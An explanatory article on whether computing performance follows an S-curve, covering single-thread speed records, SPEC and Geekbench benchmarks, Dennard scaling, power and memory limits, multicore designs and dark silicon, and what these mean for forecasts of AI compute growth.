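# Is computing growth an S-curve? Single-thread speed, total throughput and forecasts of machine learning

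## What does it mean to say computing follows an S-curve?

*The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) concluded that computer performance grew exponentially throughout the 20th century, multiplying by a roughly similar factor each year. An S-curve, or logistic curve, also starts out nearly exponential, but it bends at a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. The difference matters for forecasts of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, because many of these forecasts assume that computing power will keep multiplying.

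"Computing" can refer to different quantities, and one can grow slowly while another grows fast. In leaked test scores reported by TechSpot in *Intel's leaked 28-core Nova Lake CPU beats the Core Ultra 9 285K* (2026), a coming Intel desktop processor ran a single sequence of instructions about 3% faster than Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K, launched in 2024, and about 12% faster than the Core i9-14900KF, launched in 2023. These scores are unverified and come from pre-release samples, so the retail chip may do better. Meanwhile, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

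### One fast cook, many cooks

A thread is one sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order, just as a cook must mix the batter before baking a cake. A core is the part of the chip that carries out a thread. The clock rate is the number of ticks per second that set the core's pace. Speed also depends on how many instructions the core completes per tick, which may differ from one core to another.

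Single-thread performance is how fast a processor finishes a program that runs as one thread, like how quickly one cook makes one cake. According to the National Research Council, "computer performance" historically meant single-thread performance. Throughput is the total number of operations that a chip, a machine or a whole stock of machines completes per second across all threads, like the number of cakes a kitchen makes per hour. Modern processors have many cores that work independently, and the operating system spreads tasks over whichever cores are free (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, 2025). Adding 99 cooks to a kitchen that has one can raise its output a hundredfold, but the first cake still takes just as long. The same hundred cooks can peel one sack of potatoes in about a hundredth of the time, because no potato has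 to wait for another.

Engineers measure single-thread speed and total throughput with different tests. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body that publishes standard test programs, defines two kinds of score. For SPECspeed, testers run one copy of a program and divide a fixed reference machine's time by the tested system's time. In SPEC's example, the times are 37,556 and 2,956 seconds, which gives a score of 12.7. For SPECrate, testers run several copies at once and multiply the ratio of times by the number of copies. In its SPECrate example, the reference machine takes 638 seconds to run one copy and the tested system takes 295 seconds to run four, so the score is 4 × 638/295, or about 8.65. The ratio of times, about 2.2, reflects each copy finishing sooner, and the factor of 4 reflects running more copies. SPECspeed lets testers spread a single program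 over many threads, so a high score need not mean a fast thread. A SPECrate run with one copy, which uses one thread, comes closer to measuring single-thread performance.

The usual unit of work in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, a measure of throughput. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, so it measures work, not speed. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a language model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 16,000 years to do that much work, while 100,000 such chips working together would take about two months. Price-performance is throughput per dollar. Epoch AI found that it has risen by an average of 49% a year for the AI chips that customers buy each quarter.

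### The two curves

Exponential growth follows the formula

y(t) = y₀ e^(rt)

where y₀ is the starting level, t is time and r is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every 0.69/r years, however large it has already become. AI computing capacity sold per quarter, for instance, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which makes r about 0.92 and the doubling time nine months.

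The logistic curve has one more parameter:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The parameter r is the growth rate at the very start, when y is still far below K. The midpoint t0 is the date at which y reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/K), the starting rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unused. It is 99% of the starting rate when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and half the starting rate at the midpoint.

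The table below compares a logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 100 and begins by doubling every year, with the exponential it resembles at first.

| Years from midpoint | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 97% |
| −4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 89% |
| −2 | 25 | 20 | 67% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 11% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 94 | 3% |

On ordinary axes, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the exponential gets steadily steeper and the logistic curve forms an S. The S is steepest at its midpoint, called the inflection point, where the absolute yearly gain is largest. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the exponential becomes a straight line, which is how engineers usually draw the history of computer performance. The logistic curve starts out straight on this axis and gradually bends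 to the horizontal. Around the midpoint, a reader therefore sees the largest yearly gains on record on ordinary axes, while a logarithmic axis shows that percentage growth has already fallen by half.

### Plateau or slower exponential

Part of the dispute arises because "levelled off" is ambiguous. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) uses it to describe single-thread performance on floating-point programs, which grew 64% a year before 2004 and 21% a year afterwards. The growth rate settled at a lower value, but speed kept compounding. At 21% a year, it doubles in 3.6 years and rises almost sevenfold in a decade.

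On a logarithmic axis, a plateau is a horizontal line, whereas a shift to slower exponential growth is a kink followed by a straight line with a gentler slope. The difference matters for forecasts. A quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year takes five years to rise a hundredfold. One that grows 21% a year takes 24 years, and one that has plateaued never gets there.

Growth in AI computing has slowed at times without levelling off. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. It says signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Growth in training compute for the largest models also slowed at one point. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tentatively attributes this to the large dedicated clusters that developers needed once training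 runs exceeded about 10²² FLOP. Yet training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A drop in the growth rate is therefore weak evidence of an S-curve, since the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve keeps falling towards zero.

The curve's shape also depends on whether it counts new chips or all chips. If manufacturers sold the same amount of capacity every quarter from now on, sales would have plateaued, but installed AI capacity, the combined throughput of all AI chips in existence, would keep rising until retiring old chips removed as much capacity as new chips added.

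### The argument in five premises

Brian Chau made one version of the S-curve argument in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He thought that parallelisation, the processing of many things at once, had done the most to advance machine learning. He also thought that the main constraint had been the talent needed to split up the work, but would soon be the cost of hardware. He cited an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that a model with one trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would cost about $300 million to train, and one ten times larger about $30 billion. From this and similar trends, he concluded that the methods behind recent progress had stagnated or would probably do so within ten years.

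Chau did not rest his case on single-thread performance. A longer version of the argument starts there, and runs as follows:

1. Single-thread performance has levelled off.
2. Throughput now grows through parallel chips and larger spending, and these have limits too.
3. So computing as a whole is on the lower part of an S-curve.
4. Progress in machine learning depends on growth in computing.
5. Therefore forecasts of machine learning that assume exponential growth will fail, by overshooting.

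Growth at a steady percentage rate would count against premise 1, even if that rate were far below the old one. *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5*, from Tom's Hardware, reports leaked tests suggesting that AMD's next processor design may complete 24% more instructions per clock cycle than the current one. One generation of chips is weak evidence either way, especially when the scores are leaked.

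The limits in premise 2 certainly exist, at least for spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue after 2026. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that by the 49% yearly gain in price-performance gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent growth in capacity sold. The match is rough, since capital spending covers much besides chips, but it suggests that higher spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth and better chips for the rest. Chips also have limits. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projects that graphics processors, which run much AI work, will reach a performance plateau between 2027 and 2035 as transistors stop shrinking. That would cap the throughput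 of each chip of the present kind, but not the number of chips. A source of growth that needs neither more chips nor more money would undermine premise 2, as would evidence that the limits lie beyond the period covered by any forecast.

Premise 3 is the weakest step. Total throughput depends on the number of processors as well as the speed of each, so the single-thread record is at best an analogy for throughput. A limit on growth also doesn't determine the path towards it. Growth can continue at full speed until electricity runs short and then stop abruptly, or it can settle into a slower exponential. A new technology can also take over as an old one slows, and a succession of S-curves can approximate an exponential for decades. Any of these patterns would count against a single S-curve. Supporting evidence would have to come from throughput itself, as a growth rate that declines steadily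 over many years.

Premise 4 has good historical support. The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this mainly to larger supercomputers, which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips. Evidence against the premise would be models that keep improving through better algorithms or data while training compute stays flat. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay that also argues from limits on hardware, considers this possibility and argues that algorithms will probably reach limits too. If machine learning needs throughput and has little use for faster threads, premise 1 is irrelevant and the argument has to rely on premise 2 without it.

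Premise 5 means little without a date, because the error from extending the exponential depends on how far ahead the forecast runs. In the table above, such a forecast is 25% too high two years before the midpoint, too high by a factor of two at the midpoint, and by a factor of 17 four years after it. A forecast that stops before the bend does not fail, and other sources of progress could offset slower growth in compute. The different quantities may also slow at different times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the total compute of AI companies will grow more slowly as projects become larger and take longer to complete. The companies could still raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute. Epoch AI argues that there is no reason to expect a "wall" even after that,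 since chips will still improve and researchers can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

### How much growth an early position implies

People who place computing on the lower part of an S-curve usually mean it as a caution about AI, but taken literally, the claim also implies very large growth. If a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling and growing 2.5-fold a year, a logistic curve puts it at the midpoint in about five years, at 50 times today's level. It then slightly less than doubles in the next five years. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the quantity would reach the midpoint only about two and a half years later, but at 500 times today's level.

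Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still expect roughly exponential growth for the next few years, with a stall afterwards. Someone who expects a stall soon, as Chau did, must believe that the ceiling is close, which would mean that computing is past the early phase of its curve.

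## Has single-thread speed stopped growing?

Single-thread speed is still growing, but much more slowly than in the 1990s. The S-curve argument starts from the claim that it has levelled off, which is false if "levelled off" means that growth has stopped. The fastest processors of 2026 probably run one thread two to three times as fast as those of 2018. At the 1990s pace, they would be nearly thirty times as fast. The two-to-three-times figure is an estimate combined from several series, because no single test covers the whole period.

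### What the SPEC integer tests measure

Most long-run records of single-thread speed use SPEC's integer tests, a set of real programs that work mainly with whole numbers. The current version includes a chess engine, a database, a Python interpreter and a compiler. Each program's running time is compared with its time on a reference machine, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios (for 14 programs, the 14th root of their product), so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two other systems compare.

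Compilers can make the score a poor guide to the speed of a thread. Some automatically spread the steps of a loop over several cores when the steps do not depend on one another, so a program written as one thread runs as many. The effect varies greatly between programs. On libquantum, a simulation of a quantum computer in the 2006 version of the tests, scores are orders of magnitude higher than on the other programs, according to Hennessy and Patterson's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a chapter in the sixth edition of their computer architecture textbook. They also warn that the fastest results since 2007 all come from runs with automatic parallelisation turned on.

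### The break in 2004

In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, the programmer Jeff Preshing tried to remove the effect of parallelisation from single-thread results. Preshing gathered 5,052 results for 715 processor models, spanning 17 years and three versions of the tests. Discarding every parallelised result would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 families, so Preshing instead dropped the six programs that seemed to gain most from parallelisation and took the geometric mean of the rest.

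The method assumes that compilers can't parallelise every program. Preshing put the six programs back to check how much removing them mattered. Most scores on the 2006 tests rose, by up to 25%, but the factors for converting older scores rose too, and the trend hardly changed.

Mainstream processors became 28 times faster between 1996 and 2004, or 52% faster a year, which is a doubling every 20 months. Over the next eight years they became 4.6 times faster, or 21% a year, the same rate as on floating-point programs. These rates are approximate because Preshing drew the trend line by eye, but they are consistent with the scores of individual chips. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored 8.1 with a clock rate of 3.2 GHz (billion ticks per second). A Pentium G850 from June 2011 scored 31.7 at only 2.9 GHz. The newer chip was almost four times as fast because it did more than four times as much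 work per tick.

Some specialists reported much less growth. Bill Dally of Nvidia put it at about 5% a year, and Chuck Moore of AMD showed a graph in which single-thread performance had begun to fall. Preshing could not find another source to corroborate either claim. The disagreement may come partly from which chips people counted, since Intel made most of the gains after 2004 and AMD was designing for programs with many threads.

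### Growth rates by era

Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026) divide the record into five eras in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the same chapter in the textbook's seventh edition. They measure speed on the SPEC integer tests relative to a 1978 minicomputer and find an overall gain of about 90,000-fold. The table gives their growth rates and the doubling times calculated from those rates.

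| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

The rate in the last row is based on more years of data and is more than twice the earlier estimate it replaces. In the sixth edition, Hennessy and Patterson put growth since 2015 at 3.5% a year, or a doubling every 20 years. Patterson gave a similar figure in a 2018 talk, where microprocessor performance had "improved only 3% last year", according to the abstract published by O'Reilly. Growth that slow is close enough to a plateau to support the S-curve argument's first premise. But Hennessy and Patterson's 3.5% estimate covered three years at most, and too few results from the 2017 tests were available to plot.

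The new figure has weaknesses too. The typical number of cores per chip in the chart rises from four to eight after 2015, so some of the 9% may reflect parallelisation. But the figure may also understate single-thread growth, because every chip in the chart since the mid-2000s is Intel's, and Apple has since overtaken Intel on single-thread tests.

*48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), a separate data set by Karl Rupp of TU Wien, tracks five quantities from 1971 to 2019: transistor count, single-thread performance, clock rate, power and the number of logical cores. Clock rate and power flattened in the mid-2000s, while single-thread performance kept rising slowly and the number of cores rose sharply. This helps explain why people think growth stopped, since anyone who treats clock rate as a measure of speed will see a plateau.

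Clock rate and single-thread speed had risen together for a long time. The sixth edition of Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach* reports that clock rates grew by almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003, and by less than 2% a year afterwards. Nintil's 2020 essay *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with Intel's i9-9900KS from 2019 on Geekbench, a commercial test suite. The clock rate rose 1.6-fold, while the single-thread score rose 9.2-fold, or about 16% a year. The rest of the gain in the score, roughly six-fold, came from doing more work per clock cycle.

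### Processors in 2026

In May 2026, SPEC released a new version of its tests, SPEC CPU 2026. The first published results include a few one-copy SPECrate runs, and the table shows their scores.

| Processor | Integer score | Floating-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Pro | 7.64 | 10.9 |
| Arm Cortex-X925 core, in Nvidia's GB10 | 5.97 | 9.70 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 5.00 | 8.59 |
| Ampere eMAG (reference machine) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

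The eMAG, which Ampere introduced in 2019, was a server chip with 32 modest cores, and other chips at the time ran single threads faster. Using it as the baseline gives a rise of more than sevenfold, which overstates the growth in single-thread speed since then. The AMD processor is a laptop chip, so it does not represent the company's best. Intel has no one-copy result on the list. In ServeTheHome's own single-core tests of Intel's Lion Cove, AMD's Zen 5 and Arm's Cortex-X925, the Arm core had the highest integer average.

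Measuring a growth rate requires results from the same test at two dates, and Geekbench 6 provides them for recent chips. Apple's M1 and AMD's Ryzen 9 5950X both came out in November 2020, and both score about 2,200 for a single core, according to PC Gamer. Five years later, Apple's M5 reached about 4,200 and AMD's 9950X3D about 3,400. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's 18-core M5 Max beats 96-core Ryzen Threadripper Pro 9995WX in Geekbench* (2026) reports that the M5 Max scored about 4,350 in March 2026. The table converts these scores into annual growth rates and compares them with the textbook's figure for Intel.

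| Chips | Test | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | SPEC integer | since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |
| AMD, 5950X to 9950X3D | Geekbench 6 | 2020–2025 | 9–11% | 7–8 years |
| Apple, M1 to M5 Max | Geekbench 6 | 2020–2026 | 14% | 5.4 years |

AMD's single-thread performance grew 11% a year if measured to the launch of the 9950X3D in March 2025, or 9% a year if measured to that autumn, when the chip was still the company's latest top desktop model. At 9% to 14% a year, single-thread performance would have risen by a factor of 2 to 2.9 from 2018 to 2026.

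Intel's recent progress looks slower. Leaked scores for its upcoming desktop chip show a 12% gain since 2023, which is less than 4% a year. If every manufacturer were improving that slowly, "plateau" would be a fair description for most purposes.

A better long-run series may come from a processor database built by Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Koomey first showed the database publicly in October, in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026). His graph covers transistor counts up to 2025 but has no single-thread series. He planned to release the database officially in November.

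### How far the tests can mislead

SPEC replaces its programs every several years, which breaks the series. Hennessy and colleagues link the versions using computers that have scores on both, but the ratio between the two scores isn't constant. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* fits a regression to 780 systems tested on both the 2006 and 2017 versions and finds that the newer score rises with the older one to the power 0.94. A tenfold gain on the 2006 tests thus corresponds to an 8.7-fold gain on the 2017 tests. Linking the 2017 and 2026 versions will be even harder, because SPEC offers no formula for converting the scores and its rules ended the publication of new 2017 results six months after the May announcement.

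The 2026 version also moves the SPECspeed tests further from single-thread performance. SPEC (2026) lists more parallelism in these suites among the improvements. A Dell server scored about 8.2 on the integer SPECspeed suite with 768 threads, while an 18-core MacBook Pro scored 3.9 with 18. Anyone extending the historical record of single-thread speed will have to use one-copy SPECrate runs, which few companies publish.

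Compilers affect speed even when nothing runs in parallel. Two test logs, *SPEC INT 2017 Intel i9 14900K O3 GCC 11* and *SPEC INT 2017 Intel i9 14900K O3 GCC 15*, record the same chip at the same 5.7 GHz, with versions of one compiler released four years apart. The score rises from 10.1 to 11.2, or 2.6% a year from software alone, which is a sizeable part of the 9% annual growth. With a different compiler, the score is only 9.52 (*SPEC INT 2017 Intel i9 14900K O3 LLVM 20*). Most of the gap between LLVM 20 and GCC 15 comes from one program, exchange2, which took 241 seconds with LLVM 20 and 81 with GCC 15. Without it, the gap shrinks from 18% to about 6%.

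Few real workloads get the full benefit of the turbo clocks that raise single-thread scores. A processor in turbo mode runs above its normal clock rate while it has power and cooling to spare. On the i9-14900K, only one core can hold 6.0 GHz, and the other fast cores reach 5.7 GHz, about 5% less, according to *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026). The loss is much larger on a busy machine. Apple's M5 Pro scores 7.64 with one copy of the integer tests and 82.7 with 18, or about 4.6 per copy. Some of that drop occurs because 12 of its 18 cores are a slower type and because the copies share memory.

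Memory bandwidth can affect benchmark scores more than clock rate does. Shape of Code fitted a regression to 9,161 integer results from 2017 to 2024 and found that the score could vary by a factor of two across the systems' range of memory bandwidth, but by only about 22% across their range of clock rates. Newer systems tend to have both faster memory and better core designs, so some of the gains the regression attributes to memory may have come from the cores.

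Growth rates differ even more between types of chip. Nintil estimated in 2020 that Intel's desktop chips had improved by about 9% a year on Geekbench. Apple's phones had improved by 31% a year between the iPhone 5s and the iPhone 11 Pro Max, and Samsung's by about 37% between the Galaxy S6 and S20 Ultra. For server chips, Nintil got 27% from SPEC scores, but the newer chip had 56 cores and the older one 22, which may account for much of that. The phone chips started far behind and were catching up with existing designs. Apple's growth fell to about 14% a year after its chips caught up with the best desktop processors. Tracking only phones would therefore overstate growth in the fastest available single-thread speed, while tracking only Intel would now understate it.

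Finally, the size of a lead can depend on the test. The M5 beats AMD's 9950X3D by roughly a quarter on Geekbench but by 84.5% on CPU-Z. The CPU-Z result came from an unknown enthusiast and was reported by Tom's Hardware. None of these problems is large enough to reduce a doubling to no growth, but they make it unwise to read much into a difference of two or three percentage points between periods.

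### Why the record does not fit a logistic curve

Single-thread performance has grown too much since 2003 to fit a single logistic curve. The textbook's growth rates do fall, from 52% to 23%, 12% and 9%, and percentage growth on a logistic curve falls too. But once growth on such a curve has halved, the quantity can at most double. Single-thread growth had halved by 2003 (in the exponential formula, r went from 0.42 to 0.21), so on a logistic curve no later chip could have been more than about twice as fast as those of 2003.

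The rates in the table imply that performance instead rose about 15-fold between 2003 and 2022. Parallelised results may inflate that number, but Preshing found a 4.6-fold gain by 2012 even after removing the worst-affected programs. A series of exponentials, each slower than the last, fits the record much better.

It is harder to tell whether growth is still slowing. Shape of Code fits a straight line to the scores from 2017 to 2024, which implies that the percentage growth rate is falling. But over seven years at 9% annual growth, an exponential and a straight line with the same endpoints differ by at most about 5%, far less than the scatter among the systems tested. Apple's chips show no sign of a slowdown since 2020. Their single-thread performance grew about 13% a year from the M1 to the M3 Max in late 2023, and about 14% a year from then to the M5 Max. Even if these rates hold, a tenfold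 gain will take 18 years at Apple's pace and 27 years at 9%.

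## Why did single-thread speed slow down?

Single-thread speed grew more slowly from the mid-2000s, mainly because making a core faster required more power than the chip's cooling could handle. Slow memory and instructions that depend on one another's results added to the slowdown.

The time a thread takes to run is the product of three factors:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

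A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. At 4 GHz, a program of 10 billion instructions that averages half a cycle per instruction takes 1.25 seconds. Halving the number of instructions, the cycles per instruction or the length of a cycle halves the time, but improving one often worsens another. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation found that processors with complex instructions needed about 75% as many instructions per program as those with simple ones. But each instruction took five to six times as many cycles, so the programs took about four times as long.

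The number of instructions depends on the program, the compiler and the processor's instruction set. Designers settled on the principles of simple instruction sets decades ago, so there is little left to gain there. Better compilers still bring savings, though seldom as large as on libquantum, the outlier among the SPEC tests. *CPU DB* (2012), a study of 790 processors by Stanford University's VLSI Research Group, reports that better compilers alone raised libquantum's scores 18-fold on one Intel design.

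### Dennard scaling

The time per cycle depends partly on how fast transistors switch. Smaller transistors switch faster, and for decades they also used less power. The power used in switching is

P = C V² f

where C is capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it saves a lot of power.

In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltages by the same factor. The factor is usually 0.7 per generation of chips (Borkar and Chien, 2011, *The Future of Microprocessors*). The table shows how one such step changes each quantity, with and without the voltage cut.

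| Quantity after one generation, relative to before | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared, V² | 0.49 | 1 |
| Clock rate, f | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor, C V² f | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2.04 |

With the voltage cut, each generation fits twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size and runs about 40% faster on the same power. Without it, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so power per area doubles. After five generations it would be about 35 times as high. Even if the clock rate were frozen, power per area would still rise by 43% per generation.

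### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal passes the threshold voltage. Even when off, it leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Fast switching requires a supply voltage well above the threshold, so engineers can't keep lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold and increasing leakage.

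Horowitz, Alon and colleagues trace this problem to basic physics in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). Leakage depends on the ratio of the threshold voltage to the thermal voltage, which is set by temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. In one of their examples, changing the threshold by about 160 millivolts changes leakage a hundredfold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. At that rate, lowering a 300-millivolt threshold by 30%, as Dennard scaling requires, would multiply each transistor's leakage by about 13, and the chip would also have twice as many transistors.

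A second obstacle was that the insulating layer inside the transistor could not keep getting thinner. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004. Horowitz and colleagues found that cuts in supply voltage had already slowed at 130 nanometres.

Chip makers had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They kept supply voltages at 5 volts until the 1990s so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because a new type of circuit, CMOS, had cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold, according to the National Research Council. Then they raised clock rates much faster than the rule allowed, roughly doubling them each generation.

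The Stanford group compared Intel's 386, from 1985, with the Pentium 4. Between the two, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and the clock rate rose 200-fold. Power per area should have risen 200-fold (16 × 200 / 4²) according to the power equation. It rose only about 32-fold by 2005, because designers had found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. But those savings had stopped growing, and the fastest chips were close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gave as the limit of air cooling.

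In 2001, Intel's Pat Gelsinger predicted clock rates of 10 to 30 GHz within ten years. He also warned that, if nothing changed, such chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor (quoted in Kapoor, 2011, *Power is Getting Even More Difficult to Manage*). Heat kept clock rates below the predicted range, and even Intel's i9-14900K tops out at 6 GHz.

### Limits on work per cycle

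A core processes instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. Splitting the work into shorter stages allows a faster clock. The 386 had a two-stage pipeline, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages. The Stanford group estimated that processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz if clock rates had risen only as fast as transistor speed.

Deep pipelines use a lot of energy, so designers went back to shorter ones. More work then had to fit in each cycle, which held clock rates down even though transistors were still getting faster. The flat clock rates after the mid-2000s make the slowdown in transistor progress look larger than it was.

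Modern cores also start several instructions in the same cycle, but only if none of them needs another's result. When a program adds 100 numbers to a running total, each addition needs the previous total, so ten adders are no faster than one. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed their Itanium processor to rely on compilers to find independent instructions in advance. It worked well on regular numerical programs but poorly on programs whose branches and memory accesses were harder to predict.

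A branch is a point where the program takes one of two paths depending on an earlier result. Waiting for that result would leave the pipeline partly empty, so the core guesses the path and discards the work if the guess was wrong. In an example from University of San Francisco course slides, there is a branch every six instructions, 95% of guesses are correct, and each wrong guess loses 15 cycles. The average loss is 15 × 0.05 / 6, or 0.125 cycles per instruction. That would slow a core from four instructions per cycle to about 2.7.

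Better prediction helps, but with diminishing returns. The best predictors in the slides are right at least 97% of the time, which would raise the rate to about 3.1. At the original 95% accuracy, a pipeline deep enough to double the loss from each wrong guess would cut the rate to 2. Wrong guesses also waste energy. In one set of measurements, an Intel Core i7 threw away an average of 19% of the instructions it executed.

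A core's speed grows roughly with the square root of its number of transistors, so doubling the transistors makes it about 41% faster. This rule of thumb is called Pollack's rule, after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack. The Stanford data fit a power of 0.37 instead of 0.5, which means doubling the transistors makes a core only 29% faster. With core area in place of transistor count, the power is 0.46, and doubling the area makes a core 38% faster.

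A processor core's power use rises faster than its speed. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues fitted a curve to the most efficient 45-nanometre processors from Intel and AMD. On that curve, a core with a SPEC score of 20 needs about 10 watts, and one with a score of 40 needs about 30. Designers could accept such increases while each new generation of transistors halved the power per transistor.

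### Waiting for memory

Memory chips doubled in capacity nearly every two years, but their speed improved much more slowly. As clock rates rose, the wait for data grew from tens of cycles to hundreds, according to Borkar and Chien. They say memory speed lagged because buyers wanted large, cheap memory and manufacturers designed for that.

Processors make up for slow memory with caches, small and fast stores on the chip that hold recently used data. In the model that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues built around an Intel chip from 2008, the nearest cache takes 3 cycles to answer, the next one 20 and main memory 426. Suppose a program finds its data in the first cache 95% of the time, in the second 4% and in main memory 1%. The average wait is then

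0.95 × 3 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 426 ≈ 7.9 cycles

and more than half of it comes from the 1% of requests that go to main memory. Doubling the clock rate makes the caches twice as fast but leaves main memory as slow as before, so the average wait in seconds falls by only 23%. Real cores hide some of the delay by working on other instructions in the meantime. Larger caches also help, but misses fall only with the square root of cache size, so halving them takes a cache four times as large.

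### Faster transistors or better design?

The Stanford group separated the gains from faster transistors and better design by estimating how fast each processor would be with newer transistors. They scaled its clock rate by the measured speed of a standard circuit and enlarged its cache so that it would spend the same share of its time waiting for memory. They found that transistors and design had contributed nearly equally to the historical gain. Design and software together had improved performance about a hundredfold since the 386.

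Borkar and Chien attribute more of the gain to transistors. Of a 1,000-fold gain in Intel processors over two decades, they attribute almost a hundredfold to transistor speed, which leaves little more than tenfold for design. Much of the disagreement probably comes from pipelines, which also raised clock rates. Borkar and Chien seem to count the whole rise in clock rate as transistor speed, while the Stanford method counts only the part that comes from faster switching.

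The power limit slowed gains from both sources, because higher clock rates and more elaborate cores use more energy, but neither stopped completely. The Stanford group found that cores kept getting faster after 2005, even at the same clock rate and cache size, because of changes such as extra execution units and memory controllers on the processor chip.

### The turn to many cores

In 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and turned to chips with several cores. The number of transistors on a chip was still doubling each generation, in line with Moore's law, and designers had to decide how to use them. *Thousand Core Chips* (Borkar, 2007) estimated that doubling the logic in a single core would add 40% to its performance, while using the same logic for two smaller cores could add 70–80%.

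Lower voltage strengthens the case for more cores. A core at half the clock rate can run on about 0.7 times the voltage, so by the power equation it needs about a quarter of the power (0.5 × 0.7²). Four such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and do twice as much work if programmers can divide the work among them, but each thread runs at half the speed.

Borkar took this trade further by comparing 12 large cores with 144 small ones that fit in the same area and power budget. Each small core was about a third as fast as a large one, but together the small cores had more than three times the throughput of the large ones. They did badly on a single program because the steps that had to run in order held up the rest. They did better when several programs ran at once.

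### What happened to dark silicon

More cores did not solve the power problem, because each one still needs energy. Once transistor counts rise faster than the energy per operation falls, a chip can hold more transistors than it can power at the same time. The part that has to stay off is called dark silicon.

In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how large that part would become. They combined forecasts of transistor progress with data on more than 150 processors and 12 highly parallel test programs, and assumed that the cores' total area and 125-watt power budget would stay the same. Under the more optimistic forecast, 21% of the area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. Performance would rise 7.9-fold by 2024, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every generation.

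Other estimates were higher. An alternative abstract by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gives a dark share above 70% at 8 nanometres, and some other groups projected as much as 80%. The chip-design software company Cadence published a similar figure for 5 nanometres, based on a power budget from the 28-nanometre generation.

As these forecasts predicted, power restricted what chips could do, but designers found better uses for the transistors than leaving half of them off. They used some for cache, which needs much less power than logic. In Borkar and Chien's 45-nanometre example, a chip filled with cache would use less than 10 watts, while the same area filled with logic would use almost 90. Designers also run many cores below their top speed, which engineers call "dim" silicon, and add specialised circuits that work only when a task needs them. Because different parts of a modern chip are active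 at different times, it's hard to give a single figure for how much of it is dark.

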